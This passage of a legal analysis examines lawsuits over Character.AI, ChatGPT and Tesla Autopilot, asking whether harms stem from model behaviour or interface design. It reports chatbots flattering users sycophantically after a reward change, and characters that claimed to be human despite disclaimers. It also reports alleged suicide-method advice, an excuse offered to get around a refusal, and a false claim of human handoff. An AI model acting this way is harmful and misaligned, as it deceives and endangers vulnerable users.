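Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the distinction behind the verdict is an illusion. In his view, a social media service consists of other people's content, and choosing how to present it is a publisher's editorial decision. He also worries that platforms may respond to such verdicts by cutting back services that benefit people who had no voice at the trial.

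Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt supports Goldman with a thought experiment quoted in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*. If every video on Instagram showed paint drying, he argues, nobody would become addicted, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, so infinite scroll is not inherently harmful. Platformer reverses the experiment and expects that fewer people would be harmed if Instagram kept the harmful posts but made users tap a button to see each one, with no autoplay or notifications.

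The two thought experiments are compatible. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 teenagers use an app with harmful posts and infinite scroll, and 100 of them develop a serious problem. If a button replaced infinite scroll, 40 would. If the app showed only paint drying, nobody would with either design. Removing the harmful posts would therefore prevent all 100 cases, while removing infinite scroll would prevent 60, because those 60 cases needed both. Assuming everyone harmed with the button would also have been harmed with infinite scroll, a teenager harmed by the scrolling version has a 60% chance of being one of those 60, which would pass the more-likely-than-not test.

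Masnick's example therefore shows that the harm requires content, but the design can also be a cause. Kuhl reached the same conclusion in an order rejecting the idea that a company is immune whenever third-party content played some part. But nobody has established the real numbers for K.G.M. The instruction to ignore content was also awkward for jurors because the pull of an endless feed depends partly on what is in it.

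Goldman's objection is stronger when the feature is a recommendation algorithm. An algorithm that promotes educational videos changes both what people see and how the app works, as Platformer concedes. Calling something a design feature also doesn't show that it is a bad one. In a separate case, New Mexico argued that Meta had endangered children by offering end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message. Encryption is a design choice, but it also protects users' privacy, so a court would have to weigh that benefit before deciding that a careful company would have left it out.

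### Feeds and chatbots

Section 230 is probably a weaker defence for a chatbot company than for Instagram, because Instagram shows posts written by its users, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. The law covers information from "another" provider, and anyone who helps create information counts as one of its providers. A company could still argue that a reply merely repeats a web page or what the user typed, but that is much harder to argue about advice the model composed itself.

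Someone suing over a chatbot may therefore be able to challenge what it says as well as its interface. The First Amendment could still be an obstacle, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* a federal court distinguished defects in a chatbot app from the ideas and expression within it. That distinction is difficult to apply when a feature consists of words. If a chatbot ends every reply with a question to keep the user talking, the question serves the same purpose as infinite scroll, but removing it would change what the chatbot says.

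The settlement with the states won't do much to close this gap, because a teenager whom Instagram locks out at midnight can still open a chatbot app. The settlement lets new social media platforms join the group of rivals whose behaviour affects Meta's obligations, but PPC Land reports that it excludes products that are primarily AI chatbots.

Section 230 might still matter when one company trains the model and another builds the app. In the foraging case, Company A could argue that the plant's name came from Company M's model and was therefore information from another provider. Even if a court accepted that, the customer could use Kuhl's reasoning to reply that the green tick was A's own design.

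## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the app, its founders and Google

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had used Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, for about ten months and had become attached to a character modelled on a *Game of Thrones* queen. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that he became withdrawn and sleep-deprived soon after he started using the app, and that characters sent him romantic and sexual messages and responded dangerously when he mentioned suicide.

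Garcia sued Character Technologies, which built the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and both returned there in 2024. The case raised two problems the K.G.M. jury did not have to consider. The company's own model wrote the harmful messages, and Google had allegedly supplied technology for an app it did not run.

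### The features Garcia attacked

Character Technologies trained the model and designed the app, so Garcia (2024) had little reason to separate the two in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium*. The table sorts the main features described in that complaint and in the amended version on which the court later ruled.

| Feature | Where it comes from | Reason |
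|---|---|---|
| Three moving dots, as if someone were typing | Interface | The app can show them whatever the model writes |
| No age check | Interface | The sign-up process decides who gets in |
| No way to report a character | Interface | The screen lacks the tool |
| Human-sounding voices | Interface | Software reads the model's text aloud |
| "Uhm", stammering and talk of "I" and "me" | Model or system prompt | They are part of the reply |
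| Returning to suicide after a user had mentioned it | Model or system prompt | The same |
| No way to exclude indecent content | Both | The user needs a setting, and something must filter the replies |
| Characters labelled "Therapist" | Both | The app shows the label and the model gives the advice |
| Characters who insist they are real, despite a disclaimer | Both | The app shows the disclaimer and the model contradicts it |

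Customers also shape the characters, since anyone can create one by writing a name, a greeting and a "definition", which works much like a system prompt. A tester working for Garcia created a character instructed never to kiss anyone, but it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Such tests suggest that a customer who wrote a harmless character could not be sure it would stay harmless. Garcia's side ran them to expose defects, so they don't show how often characters ignored instructions.

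Garcia listed safer alternatives, including a chat window that looks less like a messaging app, no human-sounding voices, more prominent disclaimers and adults-only access to explicit material. Some of these changes would be easy to make, but she also proposed stopping characters from calling themselves "I", which would affect almost every conversation on the app.

### Is a chatbot app a product?

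Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective but need not prove that its maker was careless. The rule applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected that argument in part in her May 2025 *Order*. She was deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, when a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. She did not decide whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death.

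Florida's highest court has adopted a rule that gives examples of products, such as cars and chairs, without defining "product". Courts have generally refused to count ideas and words as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product in a case about how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed. The plaintiff had been hit by a Lyft driver and claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

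Conway drew the same distinction within Character.AI. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, but counted the missing age checks and reporting tools, the human mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content as design choices.

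Conway connected the two by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is more convincing for some defects than for others. An effective adults-only age check would have kept a 14-year-old out. A reporting tool helps only if someone uses it, and Garcia described a boy who tried hard to keep using the app. At a trial, she would have had to show which defects contributed to his death.

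The legal support for the distinction was also fairly weak. *Brookes* was a trial court decision, and a similar opinion about the dating app Grindr was only a recommendation that no judge had adopted when that case ended. Conway noted that courts were split on whether social media platforms are products.

Her distinction applies only to the product liability claims. She let a negligence claim proceed because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A claim under Florida's consumer protection law also survived, based partly on characters insisting that they were real people. Those claims might cover chatbot statements that product liability does not, although the companies could still raise the First Amendment. Conway declined to hold "at this stage" that the model's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*,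 a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, describes a broader ruling.

### Intimate talk and reminders

Suppose a character tells every user that it loves them. This looks like a design choice if the company trained its model to be affectionate in millions of conversations, and Conway counted human mannerisms as design. But removing a mannerism like "Uhm" doesn't change what a character communicates, while removing "I love you" does. A court could easily decide that a declaration of love is an expression within the app, like a line in a romance novel.

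A plaintiff would probably do better to challenge the decision to let children talk to such a character. The company could then fix the alleged defect without changing what adults see. Content would still matter, because someone would have to decide which characters are too intimate for children.

A reminder that the character isn't real also consists of words, but it is easier to treat as part of the product because it is the company's own statement about what it is selling. Failure-to-warn claims have always concerned statements of that kind, and some US states now require such reminders by law. Character.AI had a disclaimer that its characters were "not real". The disclaimer's size, position and timing were interface choices, so a court could consider them without judging any character's dialogue.

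The difficulty comes when a character contradicts the disclaimer. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never told her son that it was not human or that he needed to talk to a person who could help. A larger banner would not have fixed this. The company would have had to change the character's replies or interrupt the conversation, and it could argue that this meant rewriting a story. But such an interruption is probably still a warning, because it gives the user a fact about the product and the story can continue afterwards.

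It is harder to prove that a reminder would have prevented harm. The plain AI disclosure that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested had no detectable effect, although their participants had not spent months growing attached to a character. Garcia's complaint quotes a Google paper on the chatbot model LaMDA that lists both founders as authors. The paper acknowledges that people extend social expectations to human-like systems "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". The passage helps Garcia show that the founders knew of the risk, but it also suggests that a clearer disclaimer might not have been enough.

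The distinction between app and expression may therefore favour claims about features that matter less. A missing reminder fits product liability fairly well but may have had little effect, while months of affectionate talk fit it poorly but probably had more influence.

### When a supplier shares liability

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia relied on two theories to hold Google liable, and Conway allowed both to proceed.

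The first treats Google as the maker of a component. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier can be liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. For example, a company that sells cracked brake discs could be liable for a defective component, while one that sells good discs could be liable if it helps a carmaker fit them to a car too heavy for them.

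Conway accepted that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialised chips. Conway held that these allegations, if true, supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She contrasted this level of involvement with a case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, but that alone was not enough.

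Supplying computing power seems weak evidence of participation in design, since a cloud company can supply every chip an app runs on without seeing its screen. Conway also described the alleged defect as the human-like nature of the language model, but the allegations she cited included the typing dots and the messaging-style layout, which are part of the interface. At a trial, Google would have had good reason to stress this distinction, because it could have contributed to the model without having any say over those features.

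The second theory was that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. This requires that the supplier actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known, and that it gave substantial assistance. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models and to its refusal to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway found it plausible to infer that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. On assistance, she relied on allegations that Google had tailored its cloud services to the company's needs, since routine business services would not count.

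Google could have known that LaMDA was risky without knowing how another company's later app would handle a suicidal teenager, so the inference about its knowledge is incomplete. Relying on internal research to show knowledge could also discourage suppliers from studying their own models, though a supplier that does no testing may face a negligence claim for failing to discover an obvious risk.

The table applies these rules to the foraging app, where Company M supplied the model and Company A deleted its warning.

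| Ground for liability | What the supplier must know | What the supplier must do | Company M's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective component | Nothing | Supply a defective part that causes the harm | Probably not liable, since the model gave a warning |
| Harmful integration | Nothing | Substantially participate in building the part into the product | Liable only if it helped A design how the app used its answers |
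| Aiding and abetting | That A is doing wrong | Give substantial help beyond routine services | Liable only if it knew about A's wrongdoing and substantially helped |

On these grounds, a model developer that licenses a sound model and never looks at its customers' apps is fairly safe from liability. Thompson's moral test is stricter because it does not excuse negligent ignorance. A negligence claim would come closer to that test.

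Character.AI has changed where it gets its models since Sewell used the app. Garcia's complaint cites reports that after a $2.7 billion deal with Google in August 2024, the company turned to models built by others, such as Meta's Llama. A developer that only posts its weights for anyone to download would seldom participate in designing an app or know what the app maker was doing. In that case, a plaintiff suing the developer would have to argue that the weights themselves were defective.

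### The founders

The claims against Shazeer and De Freitas survived because Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them. Neither founder had the ties to Florida that would normally let a court there hear a case against him. Garcia argued that the company was their "alter ego". To prove this, she would have to show that they controlled it so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for an improper purpose and that this misuse caused the injury. The founders could renew their objection after the 90 days.

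Shazeer did so in August 2025, in a motion attached to Garcia's Senate testimony. He said the company had a board, had raised nearly $200 million and employed about 150 people when he left. Garcia alleged that the founders had started the company to escape Google's safety rules. Shazeer denied this and argued that, even if true, it would not be an improper use of a company.

Conway did not decide whether a founder who personally designs a harmful product should pay for the harm. Garcia had alleged that both founders coded and designed much of the model themselves. That may be a good reason to blame them morally, but it does not show that the company was a sham.

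### What Character.AI changed

In June 2024, before the lawsuit, Character.AI introduced voice calls, which made its characters more lifelike. But at around the same time, according to Garcia's complaint, its app-store age rating rose from 12+ to 17+. A rating can alert parents and trigger parental controls, but it does not check anyone's age.

In October 2024, the month Garcia sued, the company announced a revised disclaimer in every chat, a notification after an hour's use and changes to its models for users under 18. A year later it said it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with characters by 25 November 2025 and introduce age checks. The ban went further than redesigning the chats, and it avoided having to decide which words were suitable for a teenager. Garcia said the new policy came "too late", according to an NBC News headline listed by Tech Justice Law. The Kentucky Attorney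 General's *Complaint*, in a separate suit against the company and its founders, alleges that the app lacks effective age verification.

US federal courts generally don't allow later safety improvements like these as evidence that the earlier design was defective, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. But a plaintiff can use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

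### A settlement instead of a trial

Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies also settled with other families. Fortune (2026) reported that the settlement was "in principle", that its terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

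No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway denied permission for an immediate appeal, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). Other judges may find her order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

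Even so, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats the order as extending the reasoning in the social media cases to a generative AI chatbot. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". At a trial, the jury might have had to divide responsibility between Google and Character Technologies, which would have given model suppliers a first indication of how much blame they could expect to bear for someone else's app.

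## The ChatGPT lawsuits: one company makes the model and the interface

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and designs the app, so it can't blame another company for either. People suing over ChatGPT still have to show what was defective, and a reply that encourages a suicidal user might come from the model's weights, the system prompt, or personal details that the app stored and fed back to the model.

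The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued that August. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and advised him against confiding in his mother. The claims include design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

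The defendants are three OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Raines, one entity publishes the rules for how the models should behave, a second built and sold ChatGPT, and a third owns the GPT-4o model that Adam used. The model and the product are therefore formally divided even within OpenAI, though the division matters less when all the entities belong to one group.

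### The coordinated cases

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined *Raine* and 11 other cases into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and legal rulings for cases from several counties, though the cases can still be tried separately. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over.

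Lawyers had originally asked to coordinate eight cases, all concerning GPT-4o. Five were about deaths, including those of two minors. In the other three, the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had fed their delusions. One of these plaintiffs had no previous mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025). Another spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, according to Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025).

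Stein-Erik Soelberg, the son in the First County Bank case, also killed himself, and his estate is suing OpenAI in federal court. The plaintiffs in both suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the estate's case. Two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same chats.

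Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, in which a man says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His claim is closer to the foraging case than *Raine* is, because it involves relying on a wrong answer to a factual question.

The number of cases is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations about life as suffering. A proposed class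 action over children's data began in federal court on 13 October, and several state attorneys general have also sued. By mid-October, the coordinated proceeding apparently had no trial date and no ruling on whether the claims are legally sound.

### Flattery and the April 2025 update

The plaintiffs say GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. Sycophancy comes mainly from the model's weights, although a system prompt can increase or reduce it. The Raines call the sycophancy "heightened", which implies that a less flattering model was a safer alternative.

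OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, but the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so three days later the company began switching back to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance.

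During this stage of training, the model writes several responses, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings carry a quarter of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.70 to 0.60. If they carry half, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin. A company can therefore make its model flatter people without deciding to, by giving more weight to a button that records how people feel about a reply when they read it.

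OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness. It tried the update on a small number of users and judged the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to win approval did well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

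OpenAI first tried to limit the problem by changing the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could act quickly because it had kept the old weights. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

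This is the clearest example of an interface choice changing a model's weights. Hiding the rating buttons afterwards would not have undone that change. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed to the model's behavior.

The episode is also limited as evidence in *Raine*, because the update came two weeks after Adam died and can't have caused his death. His parents can still use it to argue that OpenAI lacked adequate tests for sycophancy while he was using ChatGPT, and that a less flattering model was feasible. But OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the parents also consider defective.

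### Memory and human-like manner

ChatGPT's memory carries information from one chat to another, using both the app and the model. The app stores details and supplies them to the model, and the model's weights affect how it uses them. The Raines say this memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and helped make Adam dependent. A natural alternative would be to switch memory off for minors, or to let it store schoolwork but not what users confide.

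Switching memory off could also remove information that might protect someone. According to the Raines, ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 and considered ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". A product could use those facts to apply stricter rules or alert a parent. The plaintiffs can therefore argue either that ChatGPT stored too much information or that it used that information poorly. The second argument seems stronger for a user in danger. OpenAI has said that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

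The law firm Tyson & Mendes describes the alleged human-like manner as first-person pronouns, expressions of empathy and a reassuring tone. In a text chat, these come mostly from the model's weights or system prompt. The obvious alternative is a plainer style, at least when someone mentions self-harm. The Raines contrast GPT-4o's manner with ChatGPT's behaviour at its 2022 launch, when they say it was programmed to refuse requests about self-harm with replies such as "I can't answer that".

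A cold refusal might drive some people away from help, so a plainer style isn't automatically safer. A company could instead keep a kind tone while refusing to give dangerous information and encouraging the user to contact someone. This narrower change would answer the objection that the plaintiffs want to ban empathy.

### Long conversations, alerts and cut-offs

The Raines say that by March 2025 Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. They object to its constant availability and to how it kept conversations going. The app's code determines whether to interrupt a long session, while the model generates invitations to continue, such as a question at the end of a reply. Alternatives include breaks, time limits and replies that let a conversation end. Meta's settlement with the states requires prompts and a daily limit for teenagers, which suggests such controls are technically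 feasible.

Time limits alone may not be enough if the model also becomes less safe during a long conversation. After the Raines sued, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for longer conversations (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Those safeguards could require changes to the model's weights as well as the app.

It is less clear whether a rule about ending conversations belongs to the model or the interface. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines called for ChatGPT to refuse when users asked about self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI changed them to say that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", though it also must not encourage self-harm. The Raines call the guidelines operating instructions, while TIME describes the 2022 version as guidelines for training.

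Whether OpenAI applies its rules through training or through the system prompt affects what the Raines can prove. The Raines say that OpenAI loosened the rules again in February 2025, and that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. A change to the system prompt could affect users immediately, but a change to rules used in training has no effect on them until OpenAI releases a model trained on the new version. The Raines would need records showing when the revised rules reached the model Adam was using.

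The missing alerts are easier to attribute to the app. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which is separate from the model that writes the replies, flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 181 with a confidence score above 50% and 23 above 90%. Nothing ended the conversation or notified his parents. OpenAI could have used those scores to trigger a cut-off or alert without changing GPT-4o's weights.

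Acting on every flag would cause many false alarms. The Raines cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose it classifies both dangerous and harmless messages correctly 99.8% of the time, and one message in 1,000 is dangerous. Among a million messages, it would flag 998 dangerous ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its alerts would be false.

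A rule based on repeated flags would work better. At the same error rate, a user would have to send about 190,000 harmless messages to produce 377 false flags. In practice, false flags tend to cluster, since a novelist writing about suicide might trigger many, but a human reviewer could check such an account before anyone contacted a parent. The strongest argument against OpenAI here is probably that it collected months of warnings about one account and had no effective way to act on them.

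The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, propose that ChatGPT refuse or end conversations about suicide and pass users in crisis to human help. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) also describes their allegation that ChatGPT falsely told him a human was taking over. OpenAI could fix that by training the model not to make the claim or by building the handoff into the app, but only the handoff would connect the user to a person.

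The Raines also argue that a cut-off was feasible because ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The comparison shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse a category of request. But a person denied a song lyric isn't in danger, so the comparison doesn't establish that refusing is the best response to someone in distress.

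OpenAI later introduced parental controls, in September 2025, and parents can now receive safety notifications about their teenagers. In February 2026 it announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). California courts, unlike federal courts, generally allow plaintiffs to use later improvements like these as evidence in strict product liability claims.

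### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says his chat history shows that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. It also says that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and says it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

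The full transcripts could matter a great deal. The Raines' own complaint quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, long before he used ChatGPT. But under the "substantial factor" test that applied in K.G.M.'s case, a product doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm, so the Raines can argue that ChatGPT made an existing danger worse.

The 100 referrals help OpenAI's defense but don't decide the case. The Raines say that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and then returned to the dangerous subject. If so, a jury could view the referrals as warnings that the rest of the conversation undermined. A better test than the number of referrals would be what happened after each one, including whether ChatGPT kept giving dangerous information.

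OpenAI's second defence is misuse. In its court filing, the company blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot. The company says its terms prohibited users from seeking advice about self-harm. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* notes that the terms also required parental consent for users under 18.

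This use seems foreseeable. OpenAI's guidelines covered how ChatGPT should respond when users discussed suicide, so the company must have expected that some would. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT suggested an excuse that Adam used to get past a refusal. A parental consent rule also offers little protection if a teenager can sign up without a parent knowing.

OpenAI also relies on having told users, in its terms, not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. That warning might help against the pastor who says he followed bad medical advice. It is less relevant to *Raine*, where the main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged a vulnerable teenager, not that he believed something false. Even in the pastor's case, the warning may not help much if the product presents its advice with confidence.

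According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that OpenAI changed its guidelines twice and has not explained ChatGPT's behavior in the last hours of Adam's life. The Decoder reports that the family also says OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. These replies concern OpenAI's own choices and don't address its argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, which will probably require expert evidence.

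OpenAI has also raised comparative fault and Section 230 as defences, though Section 230 is probably a weak defence for replies its own model generated. In the coordinated proceeding, it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", which reopens the dispute in *Garcia* over whether a chatbot is a product.

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no means of knowing the gunman's intentions and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it lacked knowledge in *Raine* if the moderation records are as the family describes them.

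### What the distinction decides

The distinction between the model and the interface matters even when one company makes both. The plaintiffs must usually show that a safer design was feasible, and that depends on which part needed to change.

| Part at fault | Possible fix | Useful evidence | What a court might order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrain the model or restore an earlier version | Training signals, test results and replies from other versions | Withdraw a version or meet a safety test |
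| System prompt | Rewrite the instructions | Dated copies of the prompt and tests of each one | Add or remove an instruction |
| Interface | Add an alert, cut-off or time limit | Moderation records and experiments with users | Add a specific feature by a deadline |

A defect in the weights is usually the hardest to prove. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no single line of code produces a given reply, so the usual search for a feasible alternative design may not fit. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers don't know precisely why a model produces one word rather than another.

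Plaintiffs may not need that level of explanation. Experts could give the same conversation to GPT-4o and to a safer version 100 times each. If GPT-4o continued it dangerously 40 times and the safer version did so twice, that would be good evidence that a safer model was feasible, even if nobody could explain individual replies. The experts would need the old weights, system prompt and stored memories, because ChatGPT's current behaviour is weak evidence of how the version Adam used behaved.

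The alleged defect therefore affects what OpenAI must disclose. A claim about sycophancy could justify a request for reward signals and tests, while a claim about missing alerts would focus on moderation records and decisions about when to act on them. Chambers notes that judging a product feature by feature can expose a company to broad demands for its internal tests and risk assessments, even if it wins. The lawyers who asked to coordinate the cases expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and collect terabytes of records.

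Courts can also enforce some fixes more easily than others. An order to notify a parent after repeated warnings is specific enough to check. An order to make ChatGPT "less flattering" would need a measure of flattery and an acceptable score. It could also quickly become outdated, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. An order dictating ChatGPT's words would probably face a stronger First Amendment objection than one requiring an alert.

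In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and it could comply with the order without changing the model.

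## Tesla Autopilot and AI agents: users told to supervise

OpenAI tells people in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT alone, and Tesla tells drivers in its manual to watch the road while the car steers. Both companies make the user a supervisor, which lets them blame the user if supervision fails. That defence is weaker if the product's design encouraged people to stop supervising. A federal jury in Miami considered such a claim in *Benavides v. Tesla*, and in August 2025 found both the driver and Tesla at fault.

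### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers within the lane and adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

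McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out this evidence in her pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

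The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) explained that this detection ran in a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes. It also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom later sanctioned Tesla over missing crash data. The company had told the plaintiffs that there was no such data, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it.

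### How the car supervised its supervisor

Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for design defect and failure to warn. Their claim about braking concerned the driving software, but the rest of their case was mostly about the interface: how the car checked the driver's attention, where it let him use Autopilot, and what the name "Autopilot" and the car's messages led him to expect.

The Model S checked whether the driver was paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it gave reminders and eventually switched off Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 of these "strikeouts" in three months. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and five audible warnings before the collision.

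Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, said Tesla should have suspended Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. Tesla objected that nobody could know whether a suspension would have covered the day of the crash, and that Moore's evidence about how suspensions affect drivers came from informal chats with Tesla owners. Bloom let the jury hear Moore's opinion, partly because the car's logs showed how often McGee was inattentive. McGee had bought the car to help with a 100-mile drive, so the threat of losing Autopilot for a week might well have changed his habits, though this is a guess.

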